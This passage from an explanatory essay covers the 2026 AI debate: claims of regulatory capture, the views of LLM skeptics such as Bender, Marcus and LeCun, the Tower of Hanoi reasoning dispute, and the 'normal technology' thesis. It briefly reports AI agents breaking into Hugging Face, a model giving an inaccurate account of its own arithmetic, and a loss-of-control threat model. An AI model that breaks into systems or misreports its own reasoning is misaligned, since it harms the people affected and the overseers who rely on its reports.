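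Accelerationists also distrust regulators. Andreessen borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers", in which Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s on principle and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. In the essay on a16z's site, he says the financial reforms of 2010 followed the same pattern, since the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger. Sacks predicts that a federal testing agency would become a "DMV for AI", where models wait in line like drivers at a license office. According to Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, Huang would add new law only where existing law has a clear gap.

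People outside the movement share part of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. The technology executive Jack Dorsey supports independent evaluations and opposes limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves.

### Who profits from which belief

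Critics accuse the people building AI of using fear as advertising, because calling a product a threat to the world implies that it is powerful. The investor Michael Burry said that talk of danger supplies "hype & puffery" for companies preparing to sell shares, and that slowing development helps those already ahead. A slower race would also save the companies money, and Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

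Several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei's September essay, according to an analyst quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Investors did not react as if the essay were an advertisement, but Anthropic had no public shares, so the losses fell on others. The analyst thought the market had overreacted and compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles per hour instead of 200.

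Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture say it wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. A Townhall column explains the mechanism well: an audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, while liability grows with the harm a product does. If audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $20 million would lose half its revenue. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Weeks later, Sacks still accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened startups. The Townhall column also faults Amodei's September essay for ignoring liability, but in November he asked for laws that leave companies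 liable.

Another version of the charge concerns donors. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. A fund associated with him recommended grants in 2025 to several groups that later publicized Coxon's resignation, including more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*. The partisan newsletter alleges that a network profits from alarm, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. The grants are a good reason to ask how independent these groups are, but they do not show that anyone is insincere, because a man who feared AI would also fund people who warn about it.

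Accelerationists have commercial interests of their own, so the story of the Baptists and Bootleggers fits opponents of regulation as well as its supporters. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Disconnect points out that the firm had promoted cryptocurrency just as loudly before that market collapsed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the interviewer says he mostly avoids venture capitalists because they find it hard not to promote their own investments. Hinton has suggested that Huang's confidence serves the commercial interests of Nvidia, which sells more chips the faster the race goes.

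### Telling belief from interest

Some of these beliefs predate the financial interests involved. Tallinn co-founded a research center on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before he invested in Anthropic. Altman argued for taking part in AI development in a private email before OpenAI existed, so he was not trying to impress customers. His later statements are less consistent. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, was describing progress as gradual and manageable by mid-2025, and called for a slower pace after the Hugging Face attack. New evidence could explain the last change, but his softer tone in 2025 also suited a company that was raising money and wanted light regulation.

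People's sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after at most four months, before his stock had vested, as NDTV reported. When a journalist asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", so his warning was a forecast rather than the disclosure of a secret. He probably believes the forecast, given what he gave up, but that doesn't make it more accurate. Anthropic's August pause is likewise better evidence of sincerity than its February change, because only the February change suited its commercial interest.

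We could learn more from future choices. Anthropic or OpenAI could support a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals, such as a cap on the largest training runs. Huang told Bloomberg he would stop supplying a developer of unsafe AI, though he called the question hypothetical, according to Mint's *Will NVIDIA supply chips to develop unsafe AI?*. Refusing an actual order would be more convincing. Sacks and Andreessen could say in advance what kind of accident would persuade them the danger is real.

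Even a proven interest would not make a claim false. Just after describing the bootleggers, Andreessen writes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". A person's interest matters most when we have only their word, and much less when someone else can check the claim. We have only their word for Huang's 0%, Amodei's 25% or a company's account of a model it has not released. But Hugging Face reported the July break-in several days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so the attack cannot be dismissed as OpenAI's marketing.

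## Skeptics who see language models as autocomplete

Builders, accelerationists and slowdown advocates mostly agree that language models will keep getting more powerful. LLM skeptics think these models imitate text without understanding it, and that making them bigger will not produce AGI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls the people who doubt that AI will transform society an "eclectic" group, and LLM skeptics are just as mixed. The linguist Emily Bender regards AGI as a sales pitch, while LeCun is trying to build human-level AI by another route.

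### What "autocomplete" gets right

Developers start by training a base model on a huge body of text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Training pushes down a number called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x_t is the token at position *t*, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the text.

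For the text "dogs chase cats", with one token per word, a model might give "dogs" a probability of 1%, "chase" 10% after "dogs", and "cats" 50% after "dogs chase". The loss is then −ln 0.01 − ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or about 7.60. If an adjustment raises the probability of "cats" to 80%, the loss falls to about 7.13. Developers repeat such adjustments over trillions of tokens.

The comparison with a phone keyboard is fair in two respects. First, the training formula does not reward truth, so if a popular mistake appears in the text more often than its correction, the model lowers its loss by giving the mistake a higher probability. Second, a finished chatbot still writes one token at a time. The model computes probabilities, software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

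But the formula specifies only what training rewards, not how a model gets a low loss. A model could predict what follows "347 × 86 =" because it has memorized the answer, 29,842, or because it can multiply. The web contains too many arithmetic problems to memorize, so a model that can multiply will have a lower loss than one that can't. Calling a model autocomplete describes its training target but doesn't establish what it learned.

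### Training on results

Developers then train the base model further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can check. The model generates several attempts at, say, a mathematics problem. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. The quantity to maximize is the average reward

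J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where *x* is the problem, *y* is an attempt by the model, and *R* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An odd solution that no person would have written gets full reward if it works, and a fluent wrong one gets nothing. So "autocomplete" still describes how a chatbot produces text, but it no longer describes what all of its training aims at.

Skeptics reasonably reply that the attempts come from the base model, so reinforcement learning may only help it find answers it could already produce. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple found some support for this in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. On 500 competition problems, the ordinary versions did about as well when both could use the same total number of tokens over repeated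 attempts. The reasoning models did better on newer and harder exams. That could mean they are better at hard problems, or that fewer of the newer questions had leaked into the training data. People found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one, but the models did worse on it, which suggests leakage.

### Bender's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that nothing can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Those intents are about something outside language, and understanding a sentence means recovering the intent behind it. Because text contains only the expressions, a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn how they relate to intents, however much text it sees.

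They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get by with vague praise, because she reads meaning into whatever it sends. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

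The story shows why fluent text is weak evidence of understanding, but it did not predict what models would be able to do. When Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, the reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the web is full of such advice, while the octopus had overheard only small talk. But that would mean the octopus failed for lack of data, and they had claimed that the amount of data did not matter.

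They also worried that a model trained only on separate texts in two languages might learn to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A skeptic who always chooses the second explanation can't be proven wrong, but can no longer use the argument to predict what models will fail at.

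Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that pictures, interaction, or the tests programmers write for their code could supply some of what text alone lacks. Developers now train leading chatbots on images and use reinforcement learning to reward them for writing programs that run correctly. The octopus argument therefore applies fully to a text-only base model but only partly to these chatbots.

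Bender made the case to a general audience in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR. They treat "AI" as a marketing label for unrelated kinds of automation and call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In their view, boosters and doomers spread the same hype, since both promise a machine of enormous power. They want people to ask what a product automates and who gains or suffers from it. A hospital buying software should ask those questions, but the answers won't show whether a program can break into a bank's computers.

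### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sold an AI company to Uber, focuses on the reliability of language models. In the New Year interview *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐…AI 투자, 닷컴버블급 과열"*, he told the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 that their most basic limit is generalization. They do well in situations that resemble their training data but tend to go wrong in those the data covers thinly. He calls this an extended form of imitation. Stephan reports in *Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren* that Marcus thinks no amount of data will make the models fully reliable.

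He also denies that past growth guarantees more. In a lecture reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he compared the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data, to Moore's Law about computer chips. Both are observed trends, and such trends can stop. He considers AGI possible, but expects it to need new ideas and a tighter combination of neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programmers work with explicit rules and variables.

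Companies have moved some way in that direction, because their models now write and run ordinary computer programs. Marcus claimed in 2025 that this had accidentally vindicated him. He has a point, but it weakens his case against the companies' current products, which already contain part of the remedy.

In 2026, an essay in Nature announced that AGI had arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that general intelligence has long meant coping robustly with new environments, and that high benchmark scores don't establish this. Despite his skepticism, Marcus has called for limits on AI. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and that May he told the US Senate that the country needed an agency to regulate AI.

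### LeCun on world models

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that would let a system work out the consequences of an action before taking it. He compares their training with a child's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is similar to the amount of text in a large training set. Much of what the child sees, such as how objects fall or block one another, rarely appears in text.

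He also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is 37% when *e* is 0.1% and *n* is 1,000. But the formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often go back and correct themselves.

LeCun's alternative is a system that learns largely from video. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel, and plans by comparing the predicted results of possible actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such systems. Unlike Marcus, he dismisses talk of danger, and in 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S."

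### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers look for world models directly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could work out the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the moves it predicted changed to match. A network can therefore build a working model of a very simple world from strings of symbols, which counts against the view that predicting strings teaches a network only about strings.

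Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports signs of planning in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model produced any of the second line, it already contained activity representing the word "rabbit", and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model had prepared the ending in advance, even though it produced the line one token at a time.

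The same study also offers some support for the skeptics' view. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model imitated a textbook explanation and described carrying the one. The researchers also said that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

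Other tests support LeCun. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes in New York, and it learned to give directions that were nearly always valid. But its answers implied a street map with impossible streets, and occasional forced detours cut its success rate to about two thirds. In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues found that a network which predicted the orbits of planets well had not learned a sensible law of gravity. These were small networks built for the experiments, as the Othello one was, so the results don't establish how good a world model the largest chatbots have. They do show that a network can predict accurately with either a sound internal model or a poor one.

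### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues published tests of reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. Marcus asked in a headline whether the results were a "knockout blow" for LLMs.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player must move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and put the *n* − 1 back on top. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1.

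The models usually solved small towers, but their success rate fell to nearly zero soon after seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the correct method in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test's design in his rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote mostly with Claude Opus. He estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The table uses his estimate. Its last column is a separate calculation that assumes a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

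| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A model cannot list the solution for 15 disks within its output limit, so its failure is not evidence about its ability to reason. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution, several models wrote one correctly. But he ran only a few trials, and the models may have remembered the program from textbooks.

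Lawsen conceded that the limit does not explain failures at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. He suggested that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually came early, around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still failed at around eight disks.

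Lawsen was right that Apple's researchers had included impossible versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Versions with six or more pairs can't be solved, but the researchers counted them as failures. They later dropped these versions and pointed out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so that early failure was specific to the models Apple tested. Gemini also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a larger boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

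The main dispute is over what a sudden drop means. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) found similar drops on nine puzzles in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Utsho and colleagues reason that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests shallow pattern matching. This doesn't follow, because a constant error rate can also produce an abrupt collapse. As the last column of the table shows, a model that made one slip per thousand moves would see its success rate fall from 77% at eight disks to 2% at twelve. Utsho and colleagues use the same kind of formula themselves to explain why long solutions fail.

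Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more exact account. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up until a wrong token wins. Because these inaccuracies are correlated, the chance of success does not simply shrink by the same factor at each step. In a simple case their formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

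where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate. If *r* is 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 100, 79% at 255 and 9% at 1,023. The general formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, although it failed completely on one task. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.)

If accumulating slips are the problem, catching them early should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time, discarded badly formatted answers, and sampled the model repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about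 one in 100 million. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so this tested execution rather than planning.

Marcus's criticism is fairly well supported, since the models could not reliably follow a procedure that a patient child could. The stronger conclusion, that they cannot reason, does not hold up. Apple's researchers asked how a model that can't reliably carry out steps in sequence could be expected to write complex code, but METR estimates that Astra now completes software tasks that take a person about a week.

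### The skeptics' record

| Date | Prediction | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed; ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Failed as a forecast of ability; reliability remains a problem |
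| December 2022 | Marcus: GPT-4 will still make foolish mistakes and invent facts | Held, and later models still do both |
| August 2023 | Marcus: companies will have no lasting technical lead, will fight price wars and will struggle to make a profit | Mostly held, by his own account |
| November 2024 | The mathematician Terence Tao: the FrontierMath problems will resist AI for "several years at least" | Failed in under two years |
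| December 2024 | Marcus, in a bet: by the end of 2027, AI will not manage eight of ten hard tasks, including a Nobel-level discovery | Open |
| January 2025 | Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | Held, except on very loose definitions |
| March 2025 | ARC Prize Foundation: scaling alone will not solve its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Models now score highly, but they used more than scaling |

Forecasts that models would stay bad at a particular test have been the least accurate. The best models solved about 2% of FrontierMath when Epoch AI released it in November 2024. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder tier, on which the best score was about 5%. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier in September 2026. Even experts sympathetic to LLMs can easily underestimate them, as Tao did.

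On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar rules, most models scored in the low single digits in March 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, well above the average person's 60%. A skeptic can fairly object that Google used reinforcement learning and a great deal of computing per puzzle, as the foundation behind the test had said would be necessary. But anyone who took the early scores as a sign that models could not handle new puzzles was still wrong.

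Predictions about reliability and business have held up better. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) notes that prices have fallen, competition has increased and profits are still hard to find, and cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. But he was already asking in 2023 whether generative AI would be a dud, and AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than even *AI 2027* projected. Three days after the 2026 article, following a sharp fall in technology shares, he declared in *Game over, man?* (2026) that the AI bubble had popped. He may be right about investors, but that would not show that the models had stopped improving, just as the crash of 2000 did not show that the internet had stopped improving.

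### Understanding, ability and danger

People who dismiss a model as autocomplete often go on to say that it won't get much better and that nobody needs to fear it. The skeptics' own positions show that these claims come apart:

| | Do language models understand? | Will they become much more capable? | Is AI dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | No | They reject AGI as a meaningful goal | Yes, in its present uses; extinction is hype |
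| Marcus | No, they imitate | Not to the point of AGI without new ideas | Yes, though he does not expect extinction |
| LeCun | Only superficially | Useful, but they will not reach human level | He dismisses existential risk |

A lack of understanding is not known to limit what a system can do. Hardly anyone thinks that Deep Blue understood chess when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess programs kept improving until no human could compete with them. Skeptics would need to show that a model cannot do some particular job without understanding. The bear emergency was an attempt to show this, but newer models passed that test.

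A halt in progress would not make the models safe either. If nobody had improved them after July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would still exist. Unreliability can add to the danger, for instance when an army relies on a system that makes mistakes. Marcus thinks AI could do grave harm through disinformation, bioterrorism or military misjudgment. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) adds phishing, surveillance and a wave of computer break-ins that October.

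LeCun and Marcus both expect machines as capable as people eventually, but built on a different design from language models. Those machines could be dangerous even if language models never are, so LeCun gives a separate reason for his calm about extinction. He argues that engineers will be able to build in goals and guardrails that keep the new systems under human control.

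## The view that AI is a normal technology

Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange, because they are not LLM skeptics and had never predicted that models would stop improving. They expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities grow fast, because a new ability makes little difference until people have built products on it, learned to use them and reorganized their work.

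Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" in a sense that includes technologies as important as electricity. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. They argue that AI is a tool today, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) agreed with them about jobs but not about danger.

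### From a method to reorganized work

The essay describes AI's spread from the laboratory to the economy as a series of steps, each with its own limits on speed. The examples come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a method | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Building products | A code editor with AI | Making the product reliable when mistakes are costly |
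| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning new habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changing organizations, laws and norms |

In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its lab, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on repeated exchange between research and real-world use, which can be slow. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round safe.

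Testing before release often misses serious faults. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

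For the last step, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual definition of "superintelligence" incoherent. They prefer to ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working without it.

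In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe losing control of AI as a two-step process in which growing capability would give AI systems more power, and the systems would then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which is meant to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep increasing but think people can decide how much power to give AI systems.

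Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This casts doubt on the prediction but does not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised the same objection to an earlier experiment. But the prediction may be hard to disprove, because researchers can't ethically persuade volunteers to seriously harm themselves.

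### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would rely mainly on email filters, safer browsers and staff training to stop fraud, and less on training the model to refuse. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

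Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licenses or bans on openly available models. MIRI's treaty is an extreme example. They think such measures could leave many products relying on the same few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders could lose access to tools that determined attackers can build for themselves. Central control would also concentrate power, which is among the dangers that worry Narayanan and Kapoor most, along with inequality and surveillance.

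Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a dilemma, since open models and competition would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one arrived. They recommend cautiously promoting both while staying ready to change course. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research might show the risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, objects to giving such risks low priority. The asteroid example partly supports that objection, because a 2% chance of impact would justify some preparation before the better measurements were available.

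In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They wrote that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their case for safety depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They cite programs that automatically search software for security flaws. These programs have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly tools of defense. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, which have weak defenses.

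Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against nonproliferation is that governments could not enforce it, since open models trail the best closed ones by only months. But resilience is also hard to achieve, because it requires many agencies and companies to act together, and they concede that the US government is bad at organizing this. They also accept that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. On that point they are closer to Amodei's proposals than readers might expect from the contrast between "normal" and "superintelligent" AI.

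### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor measure the spread of AI by how much people use it, not by how many have access. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Use of these models rose sharply after GPT-5 began switching to thinking automatically, which suggests that better product design can quickly remove some barriers to adoption.

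The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in two-week rounds. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10%. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%, largely because of the new wording. Eight months later it had reached 22%. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of American businesses would use AI in 2031. However, the survey counts a corner shop the same as a large corporation, and a business can answer yes after using AI only once.

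Where workers have adopted AI quickly, their finished output has grown much less than their activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speeding up one step leaves the others as bottlenecks, though some of the extra code may have improved existing programs without adding releases.

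Profits show a similar gap. In a 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% said AI had contributed to their organizations' operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. McKinsey reported that this share had not changed in a year, while among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. These figures are managers' own reports, and new tools often raise expenses before profits.

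Radiology shows how a job can survive rapid adoption of AI. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, a forecast he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect. This is evidence against his forecast, though one hospital's experience cannot settle what will happen to the profession.

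AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that adoption is fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and press reports put it above $40 billion by August 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A reader quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that such growth shows the two underestimate how fast AI is being adopted. The reader admits that some customers may pay for a product they barely use, and that part of the growth comes from models generating more text for the same question.

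Together the two companies were taking in about $105 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world economic output. That share is still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if their revenue tripled each year, it would pass 1% in a little over two years, which is faster than electricity spread.

### "We Must Act Now"

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their expectations about AI and jobs were toward the aggressive end of what economists believed. Many economists have since called for urgency. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* announced a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, said societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity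 and computers, but that AI "may give us only a few years".

Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, directly contradicts the normal-technology view. The statement as a whole is more cautious. It describes what AI *could* do, and its signatories ask for research, policies and institutions that would help workers, much of which Narayanan and Kapoor also want. The signatures are evidence that leading economists no longer feel safe assuming decades to adapt, but not that firms have sped up.

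### Could AI do the work of adoption?

Much of what slows adoption is work that people do, such as building the product, writing down procedures that exist only in employees' heads, training the staff and redesigning the office. AI that matched people at all of this work could carry out its own adoption, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. The blogger theahura (2026) says in *AI is not a normal technology* that nobody has explained why AI could not learn every human task, including managing other AI systems. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings.

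Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems cannot remove them. Drug trials take time, and laws and professional liability restrict what a hospital may delegate to AI. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the mid-20th century, even though the delay in modernizing it is very expensive. They also doubt that a lab could build such capable AI, because learning a job requires practice in real workplaces.

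The reply is convincing where adoption depends on permission or the passage of time. However capable the AI, finding out whether patients stay healthy for two years would still take two years. The reply is less convincing where the only obstacle is a shortage of skilled labor, because such AI would supply that labor. A new company could also organize itself around AI from the start and compete with firms that were slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning it speeds up the research that produces better AI.

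### Common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In November the two teams published a joint essay in *Asterisk* with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade.

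| Joint expectation | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly even ARC-AGI-3 | On course or early: in September Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing context |
| Before strong AGI, AI will not work alone for long periods | Already doubtful for some tasks |
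| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Open |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Under strain: in October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but Kokotajlo no longer agrees |

Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged some of the increase in how long AI can work alone. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, they and colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The mathematics manuscripts are harder to judge.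 Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and proving a theorem doesn't require running experiments.

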